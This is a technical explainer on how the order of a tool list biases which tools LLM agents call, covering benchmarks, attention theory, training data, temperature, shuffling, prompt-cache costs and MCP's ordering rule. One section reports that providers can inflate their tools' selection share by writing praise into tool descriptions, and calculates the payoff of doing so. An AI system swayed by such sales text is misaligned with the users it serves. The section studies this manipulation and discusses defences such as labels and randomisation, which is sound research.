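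A retriever that ranks tools by their similarity to the request would put the sending tool first, although the agent can't use it until it has the address. It might also leave out the tool that finds the address, because the user never mentioned an address. Yan and colleagues built a system that tries to fix both problems. It selects 32 tools meant to cover the whole task, then lists tools that produce an input before tools that need it.

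The system uses three main signals to work out which tools depend on which:

```
state fit of tool i       = share of i's required inputs already known
                            (1 if i needs no inputs)
schema flow from i to j   = share of j's required inputs that i produces
precedence of i over j    = log((times i came before j + 1) /
                                (times j came before i + 1))
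```

In the receipt example, the lookup tool has a state fit of 1 because the order number is already known. The sending tool has a state fit of 0 because both of its inputs are missing. The tool that creates the receipt supplies one of them, so its schema flow to the sending tool is 1/2. Precedence comes from successful runs on training tasks. If the lookup tool came before the sending tool in nine of those runs and never after it, its precedence would be log(10), or about 2.3.

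A small neural network uses these signals to fill the first eight places one at a time. After placing each tool, the system treats that tool's outputs as known, so tools that need those outputs can come next. The other 24 tools stay in the order the system selected them.

Yan and colleagues tested the lists on 304 ToolBench tasks with an open model, Qwen2.5-72B. The agent could make up to eight calls per task and always wrote its most probable token. They also tested a version that kept the benchmark's own 32 tools and changed only their order:

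| Tools in the list | Order | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own | Benchmark's own | 73.7% |
| Benchmark's own | Learned from dependencies | 77.3% |
| Chosen with one fixed template | Same template | 77.3% |
| Chosen for the task | Learned from dependencies | 89.8% |

The full system completed 273 tasks, compared with 224 for the benchmark's own list. The two had different outcomes on 51 tasks, and the full system completed 50 of those, a split too uneven to plausibly be due to chance.

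Reordering alone accounts for 3.6 of the 16.1 points, or about 11 of the 49 additional tasks. The other 12.5 points came only when the system also changed which tools were in the list. In 27 of the 50 newly solved tasks, the original list was missing part of the expected tool sequence, which is a more basic problem than poor ordering.

The 3.6 points don't fully measure the effect of order. The benchmark's list contained every tool in the expected sequence for only 51% of tasks, so many of the other tasks had no complete sequence to put in order. Yan and colleagues didn't test their own selection of tools in a different order, which would have shown how much order matters when the list is more complete. They also didn't try a random or reversed order, so moving a useful first tool to the top might be enough to produce the gain, even if the rest of the sequence is wrong.

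The strength of the evidence for the 3.6-point gain is also unclear, because the paper reports wins and losses for the full system but not for reordering alone. A net gain of 11 tasks would have a p-value of 0.001 if reordering gained 11 tasks and lost none, but 0.06 if it gained 20 and lost 9.

The way the benchmark judges success also affects these figures. Agents succeeded on 73.7% of tasks with the original list, even though only 51% of the lists had the full expected sequence. Some agents must have completed the task another way, or the language model that judges the answers accepted incomplete work. On 50 tasks from a harder set, the full system's success rate was 70%, against 54% for the best competing method, when judged by GPT-3.5, the benchmark's usual judge. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the rates fell to 34% and 30%, a difference of two tasks.

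A simple simulation shows why a missing tool does more harm than a bad order. *4 tools, no CSV* (Nakamura, 2026) describes a program, with no language model, that needs four tools to download a report. The program succeeded in only one of the 24 possible orders when it went through the list once, but in all 24 when it could return to tools that had been unusable earlier. Removing any one of the four tools made the task impossible.

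Language model agents can return to a tool later, so a bad order doesn't necessarily make them fail. But when the number of calls is limited, each mistaken call leaves fewer for finishing the task. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, invalid calls counted towards the limit of eight calls, which left little room for error on tasks that needed seven or more tools.

### What a fixed order does to benchmark scores

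When a benchmark always lists tools in the same order, its scores reflect both how well a model chooses tools and how well that order suits the model. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, found an extreme case in MetaTool, a benchmark for tool selection. In one file, all 995 questions list the correct tool first among ten candidates, and Lee found no documentation of this. A program that always picked the first tool would score 100% on that file.

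Munot tested three models on MetaTool's single-answer questions, including the kind that Lee examined, and found that their ranking changed with the position of the correct tool. GPT-6 Luna Decisions was the most accurate when the correct tool came first and the least accurate when that tool came tenth, so someone who saw results for only one of these orders could choose the wrong model.

Alphabetical order can also be unfair, though less obviously. Jia and colleagues kept it in OSWorld-MCP for consistency, even though Gemini scored higher with a shuffled list. A fixed order makes results easier to reproduce, but it doesn't make them fair to every model, since another model might do better with the alphabetical list.

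A fixed order is less of a problem when researchers compare two versions of the same system. Lee compared ways of restricting a model's output while keeping the prompt identical, so the order of the tools couldn't differ between conditions. Even then, the size of an improvement might change with a different order. For example, a new prompt that makes a model pick the first tool more often would appear to improve results greatly on MetaTool's 995 questions.

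### Why one reshuffle can't measure order sensitivity

Chance alone can change a benchmark score as much as reshuffling the tool list does. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, a coding agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of at least 2.1 points, about the size of Gemini's overall gain in OSWorld-MCP.

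Scores tend to vary more between runs on longer tasks. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) ran five models on the Berkeley benchmark with ten random seeds each. Scores were stable on single-turn tasks but varied by up to about 3% in longer conversations, where a small early difference can affect every later call.

Noise can account for most of an apparent order effect. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tested three closed models on multiple-choice questions, and two of them changed their answers about as often when the same order was repeated as when the order changed.

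A single reshuffle can also miss a large effect. If an agent completes a task only when the right tool is in the top half of the list, order decides every outcome. With a separate random order for each of 200 tasks, such an agent will score about 50%. Shuffling all the lists again will reverse the outcome of about half the tasks, but the overall score will still be about 50% because it averages over 200 different orders.

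Comparing a shuffle with the benchmark's original order therefore shows only whether the original order is better or worse than a random one on average. In the imagined example, the agent would score 100% if the original order always put the right tool first, and 0% if it always put it last. Comparing either score with the shuffled score would not show how much the score could vary between other fixed orders, such as alphabetical order and the order in which servers connected.

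Measuring whether list order affects task completion requires the same experiment as for tool choice, with several orders and some repeats of the same order, except that it records whether each task succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats an agent's response to changes that preserve meaning, such as reordered data fields, as part of its reliability. Reordering a tool list is such a change when the order carries no information about the task.

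Detecting a small effect of list order on task completion takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of coding agents on 500 tasks, where it took about 9 runs to detect a 2-point difference and about 36 to detect a 1-point difference. OSWorld-MCP and Yan and colleagues' test set have fewer tasks, so they could need more runs to detect a difference of the same size.

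## Why would a model favour one place in the list?

A model could favour one place in the list because its architecture gives earlier text more influence, or because the right tool was often in the same place in its training examples. The way the model picks its output can then turn a slight preference into a near-certain choice. No published experiment shows how much each of these factors contributes to tool choice. Most of the evidence comes from small networks, search models and multiple-choice questions.

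### Earlier text can influence everything after it

Language models such as GPT and Claude are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token by mixing in information from other tokens. These models generally use causal attention, in which each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens.

In the Lisbon example, the model processes `skycast_weather` without any information from the other two weather tools. It can use `skycast_weather` when it processes `metro_weather`, and both when it processes `openfield_weather`. When the model is about to name a tool, it can use all three definitions. But information from `skycast_weather` can reach that point by more routes, because it can also pass through the two later definitions.

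Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, a study led from MIT, worked out how such routes add up. They multiplied the attention weights of successive layers to get the share of a token's content that comes from each of the original tokens. Suppose there are three tokens, and each divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see. The third token's content then comes from:

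| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 17.6% | 3.7% |

In the second layer, token 3 again takes a third of its content from each of the three tokens. By then, half of token 2's content and a third of token 3's come from token 1, so token 1's share of token 3 becomes 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 61.1%.

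Wu and colleagues proved that token 1's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text contains. After t layers, the share of the token in position j is at most C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t, where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1, so this bound shrinks faster for later tokens. The first token of a real prompt usually belongs to the template's opening line, not to a tool, so the relevant result for a tool list is the decline from earlier tokens to later ones.

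Positional encodings, which represent where tokens are, can have the opposite effect. Common types weaken attention between distant tokens, which favours tools near the end of the list. One type divides the attention weight by e^m for each token of distance. With t layers, the strongest influence comes from about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back. If m is 0.1, that is about 95 tokens back with 10 layers and 190 with 20. Adding layers therefore moves the strongest influence towards earlier text, while increasing m moves it towards recent text. Rotary encoding, another popular type, has a similar but weaker effect.

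The researchers checked the theory with small networks that had to find the item matching a query among eight labelled items. In the test, which resembled a choice between identical tools, the same item appeared in two positions. Only one copy had the correct label, and the researchers swapped which copy that was. Networks with more layers favoured the earlier position more strongly. During training, the matching item had been equally likely to be in any position, so this preference came from the architecture.

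The proof leaves out residual connections, which carry each token's content forward from layer to layer and are standard in real models. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) included them in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* and found that the first token doesn't necessarily end up with all the influence. With a realistic number of layers, the beginning and end of the text often have more influence than the middle.

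Nobody appears to have tested either theory on tool lists by changing a model's attention, depth or positional encoding and measuring which tools it chose. Existing results on tool choice fit the theory only in part. Many models favour the first slot, as expected, but GPT-5.4-nano switched from favouring the first slot to the second in some of Wang's tests. Its architecture was the same throughout, so architecture alone can't determine which slot it favours. One conjecture is that causal attention might even help the later tool in some cases, because the model can compare the second description with the first while processing it, but not the reverse.

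Blankenstein and colleagues found lower combined bias scores in larger Qwen 3 models, with a notable drop at 32 billion parameters. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that larger models depended less on position when answering multiple-choice questions. These findings raise another difficulty for the theory, which might lead one to expect larger models to lean more towards early tools because they usually have more layers. However, larger models may also be better at telling options apart, which would leave fewer close choices in which position could affect the result.

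Changing the architecture can remove order effects altogether. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for models that take images as well as text. It gives the items in a list the same position numbers and stops them from attending to each other. The only remaining differences between orders were tiny and came from the sequence in which the computer added numbers. Fixing that sequence removed them. The model therefore gets information about position through attention and position numbers, but training can still determine how it uses that information.

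### What training could teach

If the right tool came first more often than elsewhere in a model's training examples, choosing early tools would have been a useful shortcut. The best direct evidence that such shortcuts form comes from search models. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained four versions of each of eight small models to match questions with documents, using about 41,000 examples per version. In the training documents, the answer was always at the beginning for one version, in the middle for another, and at the end for a third. For the fourth, the answers were evenly spread.

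All eight models became best at finding answers in the part of the document where answers had appeared during training. On a benchmark of short passages, a version of GPT-2-medium trained on answers at the beginning scored 59% lower in its worst position than in its best. For a version trained on evenly spread answers, the gap was 8%. Both versions had the same architecture, so the training data caused the difference. This training could also reverse a model's initial tendency, as models with causal attention had favoured the end of the document beforehand.

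These models had at most 1.1 billion parameters, and the experiment varied the position of an answer within a document, not of a tool in a list. The equivalent experiment for tool lists would train copies of one model with the right tool in different positions, but nobody seems to have published one.

Some tool data is lopsided. In one MetaTool file, the correct tool is listed first in all 995 questions. *xLAM* (2024) and *TxAgent* (2025), which describe models trained to use tools, both shuffled the tool lists in their training data so that the models wouldn't learn to rely on order. This shows that the developers saw a risk, but not whether, or how much, unshuffled lists would have biased their models.

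To test whether training can create a preference for a particular tool, Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one language-identification service. The service's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training, and to only 12.8% by the end. The experiment provides no evidence about position, because the text promoted a tool and not a place in the list.

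Training may explain the first-slot effect in commercial models, but this is a conjecture. The effect could come from tool-use examples that list tools in a search program's ranking, with the best match first. It could also come from ordinary writing such as news articles, which tend to put the key facts near the beginning. The companies would have to examine or vary their training data to find out.

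Architecture can also affect which position bias a model learns from its training data. Wu and colleagues trained small networks on data in which the matching item was always first or last. Networks with positional encodings learned to favour both ends, while networks that had only causal attention to indicate order learned to favour only the beginning.

### How a small lead becomes a large share

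For two otherwise equal tools, suppose being listed first adds 0.5 to a tool's score, which is its advantage in log-odds. At temperature 1, the model chooses the first tool with a probability of e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 1), or 62%. At temperature 0, it always takes the likelier answer, so the first tool gets 100% of the choices. The table compares this small lead with a larger one:

| Temperature | First-slot share with a lead of 0.5 | First-slot share with a lead of 2 |
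|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 98% |
| 1 | 62% | 88% |
| 2 | 56% | 73% |

A small internal bias can therefore produce a large first-slot share at temperature 0. Wang's two small GPT models chose the first of two identical listings in about 86% of trials at temperature 0. If the first tool's lead followed a bell curve across trials, with a standard deviation of 0.5, an average lead of 0.54 would produce that share. The same leads would give about 63% at temperature 1. But an average lead of 5.4 with a standard deviation of 5 would also produce 86% at temperature 0, so the share at temperature 0 doesn't measure the strength of the bias.

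Temperature can't explain every large share. Li and colleagues used each provider's default temperature, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus still chose the first of two order-placing tools in all 100 trials of some comparisons. If the temperature was 1, a lead below about 3.5 (odds of 33 to 1) would produce such a run less than one time in 20. A smaller lead would be enough if the provider also used top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens. With a top-p of 0.8, a lead of only 1.4 would give a tool an 80% chance before the discarding, so it would always be chosen.

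Blankenstein and colleagues measured the effect of temperature on GPT-3.5's bias, using their groups of five tools. As the temperature rose from 0 to 2, the combined bias score fell by roughly a fifth, from about 0.350 to 0.285. Raising top-p from 0.7 to 1 lowered the score only from about 0.346 to 0.340.

A small first-slot lead would have produced a much steeper fall. An agent that gives the first of five equal tools a lead of 0.5 always picks that tool at temperature 0, for a combined score of 0.4. At temperature 2 it picks that tool 24% of the time, and the score drops to 0.02. GPT-3.5's bias must have had a stronger basis. Its leads may have been large, or the brief reasoning it wrote before each call may often have left little uncertainty about which tool to name. The combined score mixes position effects with tool preferences, so the test doesn't show how much the position effect alone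 changed.

Reasoning before choosing might weaken position effects by giving the model a better basis for its choice. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* found that adding "Let's think step by step" reduced position bias on multiple-choice questions in almost all models. In tool choice, however, all seven models in *BiasBusters* wrote some reasoning and still had substantial position bias.

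A small lead matters most when a model's two best options are almost tied. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* compared questions whose answers changed with the order of the options with questions whose answers didn't, across 41 open models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. When one question of each kind was picked at random, the one whose answer changed typically had the smaller gap between its top two options about 85% of the time. The pattern held even among questions the model got wrong in every order. The study doesn't establish whether the model's uncertainty causes the changes.

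Multiple-choice options usually have letters and tools don't, so some of these flips could reflect a preference for a letter rather than a position. *Prism-1* (2026) tested the effects of letter and position separately in Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B. Changing only the letters changed 9.1% of Gemma's answers and 14.0% of Qwen's. Moving the options while each kept its letter changed 12.0% and 22.7%, so position also mattered.

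Order affects similar tools most partly because the model scores them almost equally, but this does not explain why it favours one position. When tools are identical, even a slight positional bias from architecture or training could decide the choice.

### Reading the choice before the model writes it

A model's hidden state is the set of numbers it has computed at a given point in the text. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used hidden states to predict which tool a model would call. (Zekun Wu led this study, and Xinyi Wu led the MIT analysis.) For each tool, they averaged the hidden states from a few example requests. Their prediction, called the readout, was the tool whose average was most similar to the hidden state at the end of a new prompt, before the model had written anything.

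One test of ordering gave three open models 995 MetaTool requests, each with ten similar tools in two different orders. Reordering changed the chosen tool for about 16% of requests with Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, and 13% with Llama 3.1 8B. Repeating the same order changed the choice for only about 1% or less, so noise explains few of these changes.

The researchers then looked at the requests where the answer had changed. If the readout depended only on the request and the set of tools, it would match the answer from the other order as often as the answer from its own. These are the counts from each model's last layer:

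| Model | Readout matched the answer given in the same order | Readout matched the answer given in the other order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 172 | 75 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 76 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 80 |

In Gemma, the readout tended to match the tool that the model was about to choose. Even when that tool was the later of the two answers in the list, the readout matched it 57 times and the other answer 31 times, so it wasn't just matching whichever answer came earlier. The new order had therefore already changed Gemma's internal state, in line with its new choice, before the model started to write.

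Only Gemma met the standard that Zekun Wu and colleagues had set in advance. In Qwen, the similarities to the ten tools were almost tied, which made the readout unreliable. After seeing this, the researchers tried reading the state after the opening of the answer. Qwen then met the standard at a middle layer, with 128 matches against 77, but Llama still did not. Even a successful readout may reflect only how the model interpreted the request and the list, not yet a decision about which tool to call.

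Position had much less influence when the tools did different jobs. In another test, Zekun Wu and colleagues listed 15 tools, such as a calculator and a music player, in five different orders. Across five models, the tool that a request needed accounted for 15% to 18% of the variation in hidden states, while that tool's place in the list accounted for less than 4%. The instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters chose the right tool nearly every time and showed no consistent preference for the beginning or end of the list.

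## What does shuffling the tool list fix, and what does it cost?

Shuffling the tool list stops position from favouring any one provider on average, but it doesn't help the agent find the better tool. It can also make the agent several times more expensive to run, because model companies charge much less for prompts that begin exactly like a recent one. A host avoids most of that cost if it shuffles once per session instead of before every request to the model.

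### What a random order guarantees

A uniform random order makes every possible order of the list equally likely, so each of K tools has a 1/K chance of landing in each position. Suppose the tools are identical and the agent picks the tool in position p with probability s_p. Any given tool's chance of being chosen is then:

```
P(tool) = 1/K × s_1 + 1/K × s_2 + ... + 1/K × s_K = 1/K
```

The agent always picks some position, so s_1 to s_K add up to 1 and the total is 1/K. This holds whichever position the agent favours and however strongly, so a host can shuffle without first measuring its model's bias. That is convenient because models favour different positions. In Wang's exploratory trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second position and the other models favoured the first.

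The guarantee applies to the average over many shuffles. If a host shuffles two tools 100 times, there is about a 6% chance that one of them comes first at least 60 times. Rotating the list instead balances the positions exactly.

Some programs keep tools in a data structure with no defined order. The list may then come out differently each time, but some tools may still be more likely than others to come first, so this isn't necessarily equivalent to a random shuffle.

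### What shuffling leaves alone

Even after shuffling, each choice still depends on the order. Swapping two identical listings changed most of the models' choices in Wang's trials, and it would change them just as often if the original order had been random. If a user's agent fails a task because an unsuitable tool came first, another user's better order doesn't help them.

If an agent always picks the first tool listed, shuffling the list makes it pick at random. With Chu and colleagues' three question-answering services in a fixed order, such an agent would be right from 12% to 64% of the time, depending on which service the host listed first. With shuffling, it would be right about 43% of the time, the average over the fixed orders. Shuffling keeps the agent from always using the worst service, but a host that knows which service is best would get more correct answers by listing it first.

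Shuffling doesn't restore the choices that the agent would have made without a position effect, either. Suppose tool A is better than tool B, and the agent responds to this by adding 1 to A's score in a conditional logit. The table shows how often it picks A as the boost from the first slot grows:

| Boost from the first slot | A chosen when first | A chosen when second | A chosen with shuffling |
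|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% |
| 20 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The agent responds equally strongly to A's quality in every row. But when the position effect is large, A's quality rarely determines which tool the agent picks, and shuffling only ensures that A and B benefit from the first slot equally often.

Shuffling also doesn't remove preferences for particular names and descriptions. In Wang's preregistered experiment with two tools, adding all four kinds of praise raised a tool's share from 53% to 96% for GPT-5.4-nano and from 47% to 90% for GPT-5.4-mini. Each tool came first in half of those trials, so a provider could expect roughly these shares from a directory that shuffled its listings.

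Wang used these results to calculate what providers would gain from praising their own tools. For GPT-5.4-nano, praise multiplied a tool's odds of being chosen by about 23. If only one of two otherwise equal providers uses praise, it gets 23/24 of the selections, or 96%, instead of a fair 50%. If its rival already uses praise, adding its own raises its share from 4% to 50%. Either way it gains 46 points, so praise is profitable unless it costs more than 92% of what the provider earns from a 50% share. For GPT-5.4-mini, the limit is 82%.

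Once both providers add praise, they are back to an even split but worse off than if neither had, which Wang describes as a prisoner's dilemma. Shuffling doesn't remove the incentive to add praise. In Wang's model, a directory would also have to hide sales text from the agent. Wang made this calculation after seeing the data, and extending it to more than two tools relies on the model's assumptions.

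Shuffling can also discard useful information. If a retriever has put the closest match first, a random order hides that ranking from the model. Yan and colleagues also found a small gain from listing tools in the order a task needs them. A host can limit this loss by shuffling only the tools it treats as equivalent.

### Why a new order costs money

With causal attention, later text can't change the computation for earlier text, so a model company can store the computation for the opening of a prompt and reuse it for another prompt with the same opening. This stored computation is called the prompt cache. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the cache works only when the two openings match exactly, and that the tools must be identical too.

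Tool definitions usually come near the start of the prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* puts tools first, then the system prompt, then the messages, and says that changing a tool definition invalidates the entire cache. Swapping two tools has the same effect, even if their wording is unchanged. The model then has to process the whole conversation again, since all of it comes after the tools.

Claude Opus 5.5 normally costs $4 per million input tokens. Storing tokens in the cache for five minutes costs $5 per million, and reading them back costs $0.20 per million. Claude Fable 5.2 normally costs $8 per million input tokens, but reading from the cache also costs $0.20, which is one-fortieth of the normal price.

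These discounts matter most for agents, because the host sends the whole conversation back to the model after every tool call. Suppose a task takes 20 requests to the model. The tools take up 55,000 tokens, which is Anthropic's figure for a typical five-server set-up. The first request contains another 5,000 tokens, and each later request adds 1,000. At the prices for Claude Opus 5.5, the input costs:

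| Tool order | Input cost of the task |
|---|---|
| Same in every session, with the tools already in the cache | $0.39 |
| New order for each session | $0.66 |
| New order for each request, without caching | $5.56 |
| New order for each request, with caching switched on | $6.95 |

This example assumes each request starts before the cache expires. Shuffling for every request costs at least eight times as much as shuffling once per session. It costs even more with caching on, because the host pays to store prompts it will almost certainly never repeat.

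Caching itself doesn't affect position bias, since Anthropic states that the model's response is the same with or without it. But tokens read from the cache don't count towards Anthropic's rate limits, so a host that shuffles constantly may also reach its limit sooner.

Varying the order is cheaper when tools are loaded on demand, because newly found tools enter the conversation later and leave the cached opening intact, as Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* explains. A host that runs its own search could therefore shuffle the matches before returning them.

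Developers who let Anthropic's API load an MCP server's tools as a set can't shuffle those tools, because they have no control over the order within the set.

### The Codex fix

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used to change the order of its MCP tools by accident. In *Fix cache hit rate by making MCP tools order deterministic*, Park (2025), a Codex user, traced the problem to a hash map, a data structure that doesn't guarantee any order. The tools could be listed in a different order on each turn of a conversation, which made the cache useless.

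Park had been reaching Codex's usage limit unusually fast, with less than 1% of input coming from the cache. The fix put the MCP tools in a consistent order by sorting them by full name, which begins with the server's name. According to the record of the change in OpenAI's code, sessions with MCP servers then used the cache almost as well as sessions without them. Bolin, who works at OpenAI, later confirmed that the inconsistent order had been a bug.

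Park chose alphabetical order because it needed little new code. Keeping the servers in an ordered data structure would also have worked, but it would have required a much larger change. The fix includes an automated test that checks that Codex's own `shell` tool comes first, followed by `test_server/cool`, `test_server/do` and `test_server/something`.

Nobody reported whether the fix, which sorted tools by name, changed which tools Codex called. Sorting by name favours servers early in the alphabet, but the earlier order may not have been fair either, since a hash map doesn't necessarily put each tool first equally often.

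Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* lists shuffled tool definitions among the mistakes that broke the coding agent's cache, along with a detailed timestamp in the system prompt.

### MCP's ordering rule

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the July 2026 version, says that "Servers SHOULD return tools in a deterministic order," which means the same order every time unless the set of tools changes. The previous version, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025), had no such rule. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the addition as a minor change and gives caching as the reason.

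The rule applies to servers, so a host can follow the standard and still shuffle the tools after it receives them. Shuffling also works better on the host. A server often belongs to a single provider, so shuffling its tools can't stop that provider from always coming before another. The July version also lets hosts, and in some cases shared systems between the host and the server, keep a copy of the list for a period the server suggests, which is five minutes in the specification's example. If a server shuffled its tools, everyone who used the same copy would get the same order.

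### Random order or one standard order?

Wang argues that registries, the directories where agents find tools, should randomise or rotate their listings, partly because other defences worked unevenly across models. A warning in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners reduced the effect of sales language for only one of five models. A "Sponsored" label reduced it by 26 to 34 percentage points for four models, but hardly at all for DeepSeek-V3. A registry serves many different agents, so it can't rely on a defence that works for only some of them, while a random order evens out any position bias.

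Wang didn't test a whole registry that listed its tools in random order. The random order would also help only if the host kept it. Codex, for example, sorts tools by name, which would undo the shuffle.

Oberai, Bisht and Pathak argued instead for a standard order set by the MCP specification, in *Why Agents Make Different Decisions with the Same Tools* (MCP Dev Summit Bengaluru, June 2026). They complained that server developers choose the order themselves, and that most use alphabetical order without thinking about its effects. They suggested grouping tools by function, such as those that read data, those that change it and those that send notifications.

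Their main concern was predictability. They proposed testing each agent on 50 to 500 scenarios with known correct tools, and delaying a release if fewer than 95% of the results matched. The Agentic AI Foundation's *56 things we learned from MCP Dev Summit Bengaluru* also highlights this part of the talk. A stable order makes such tests easier to interpret, because a failure after a model update can't be the result of a new shuffle.

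According to the slides, tool order causes about 10% variation, and order and four other causes together account for more than 50%. The slides give no source for either figure and include no test of whether grouping tools by function improves an agent's choices.

A stable order makes behaviour more repeatable, but it keeps the same tools in front, which is unfair to the others. Grouping by function doesn't solve this, because two competing email tools belong in the same group and one still has to come first. A single ordering standard for all hosts could make the unfairness worse. Hosts currently order their tools in different ways, so a provider that comes last in one may come first in another. If every host used the same rule, the same provider would have the advantage everywhere. If the rule depended on names, providers could rename their tools to move up.

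A random order can be repeatable. For each tool, the host can combine the tool's name, the session's ID and a secret key into a scrambled number called a hash, then sort the tools by that number. The order then stays the same throughout the session but differs between sessions, and providers can't predict it. If a task fails, a developer can recreate the exact list. If a tool disappears, the others keep their relative order.

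Shuffling the list once per session, then keeping that order until the session ends, removes much of the conflict between randomising and predictability. A company whose agent uses only its own tools has little reason to shuffle, because no outside provider loses business if the order stays fixed. The case for randomising is much stronger when a registry or host lists tools from competing companies.

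### How often should the order change?

A host could shuffle the tool list once per request to the model, once per session or once per user. No published experiment seems to have compared these three options, but their effects on fairness and cost are easy to calculate for a simple case.

Suppose an agent always picks the first of two equivalent tools. It makes 1,000 choices, with 20 in each session and 100 for each user. If the order changes for every request, the host makes 1,000 separate draws, so the tools end up with nearly equal shares. If it changes for each user, there are only ten draws, and one tool could easily get seven users out of ten. The table gives the standard deviation of a tool's share for the three kinds of shuffling, along with the costs from the earlier example:

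| When the order changes | Typical distance from a 50% share | Input cost of the example task | Order within a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request | 1.6 points | $5.56 to $6.95 | Changes between steps |
| Every session | 7 points | $0.66 | Stays the same |
| Every user | 16 points | $0.39 to $0.66 | Stays the same |
| Never | 50 points | $0.39 | Stays the same |

Shuffling the list for every request is the fairest option for providers over a short period, but it could disrupt tasks with several steps. MCP's documentation describes a shopping server whose `create_basket` tool returns an ID that the agent must include when it adds an item. If two shops offer similar tools and the order changes between steps, an agent might create a basket at one shop and then try to add an item at the other, where the ID wouldn't work. Agents may usually avoid this because they can see their earlier calls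 in the conversation, but nobody appears to have measured how often they switch providers partway through a task.

Giving each user their own fixed order makes problems easier to reproduce, because the list stays the same from one task to the next. But a user whose list starts with a poor tool gets that order every time, and one very active user can send a lot of business to a single provider. The lower cost in the table also applies only if the user returns before the cache expires. Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes by default, or an hour at a higher price.

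Shuffling the list once per session avoids most of these problems. The order stays the same within each task, a user who gets a bad order gets a different one next time, and the providers' shares even out over many sessions. It adds some cost because sessions with different orders can't share the same cached tools.

Anthropic never shares a cache between organisations, so if each customer connects through its own Anthropic account, the host can give each one a different tool order without losing any cache savings between customers.

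A busy host with a single account can keep a few orders in the cache instead. If it offers five equivalent email tools, it can rotate them through their five positions and leave the rest of the list unchanged. Each email tool then comes first among the five equally often, and the host needs only five versions of the list. In the example with 55,000 tokens of tools, storing the four extra versions costs $1.10. These stay cached with no further storage charge as long as a session uses each version at least once every five minutes.

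## Can averaging, filtering or training remove the effect?

Averaging over every possible order of the list removes the effect but is practical only for very short lists. Averaging over a few orders leaves part of it. A host can also filter the list and draw one suitable tool at random, which removes most position bias but ignores differences in quality. Training on shuffled lists has given small and sometimes strange results. In the main comparison of methods, the complete fix that needed the least computation was a change to the model's attention. Hosts can't make that change to a closed model, and the comparison didn't test tool choice.

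### Averaging over several orders

To average over orders, a host does the following:

1. Choose the orders, such as the K rotations of a list of K tools.
2. Send the model the same request once in each order, without running any of the tools it calls.
3. Match the answers by tool, not by slot. If the model calls the first tool in order AB and again in order BA, it has chosen A once and B once.
4. Combine the answers by a vote, by the mean probability of each tool, or by its mean log-odds.
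5. Run the winning tool once.

Voting requires only the name of the chosen tool, but the other two rules require probabilities. A host can estimate these from repeated calls if the API doesn't return them.

Suppose an agent chooses tool A 88.1% of the time when A is first and 50% of the time when A is second, as in the earlier conditional logit example:

| Measure | A first | A second | Mean | A's combined probability |
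|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 88.1% | 50% | 69% | 69% |
| Log-odds of A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 73% |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of A's odds. Under the conditional logit, being first raises A's log-odds by as much as being second lowers them, so averaging the log-odds over the two orders removes the position effect. Their mean of 1 converts to a probability of e/(e + 1), or 73%, which is how often the agent would choose A if position had no effect. Averaging the probabilities doesn't remove the effect, because being first raises A's probability by 15 points from 73% while being second lowers it by 23.

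For longer lists, the host averages the logarithm of each tool's probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

```
score(tool) = exp(1/K × sum over the K orders of log P(tool in that order))
P(tool)     = score(tool) / sum of all the tools' scores
```

This recovers the position-free value only if each slot adds the same amount to every tool's score. Wang's trials with praise contradict that assumption.

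Averaging probabilities is worth the extra calls only if the host then always picks the top tool. If the host instead picks at random according to the mean probabilities, A gets 69% of the requests. Shuffling the list once and making one call gives A the same share with half as many calls. Always picking the top tool makes the choice stable, but it gives A all of these requests even though the agent only leaned towards it.

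Voting has a similar effect. With one vote in each order, A wins both votes 44% of the time, B wins both 6% of the time, and they split the other 50% of the time. If the host breaks ties at random, A again wins 69% of the time. With ten votes in each order, A wins about 97% of the time.

### What the extra calls cost

Using all K! orders makes the result independent of the order the tools arrived in. Rotations need far fewer calls, but every call still includes the whole list, so the number of tool definitions the model has to read grows with the square of K:

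| Tools | Calls for all orders | Calls for rotations | Definitions read with rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | 25 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 10 | 100 |
| 20 | About 2.4 quintillion | 20 | 400 |

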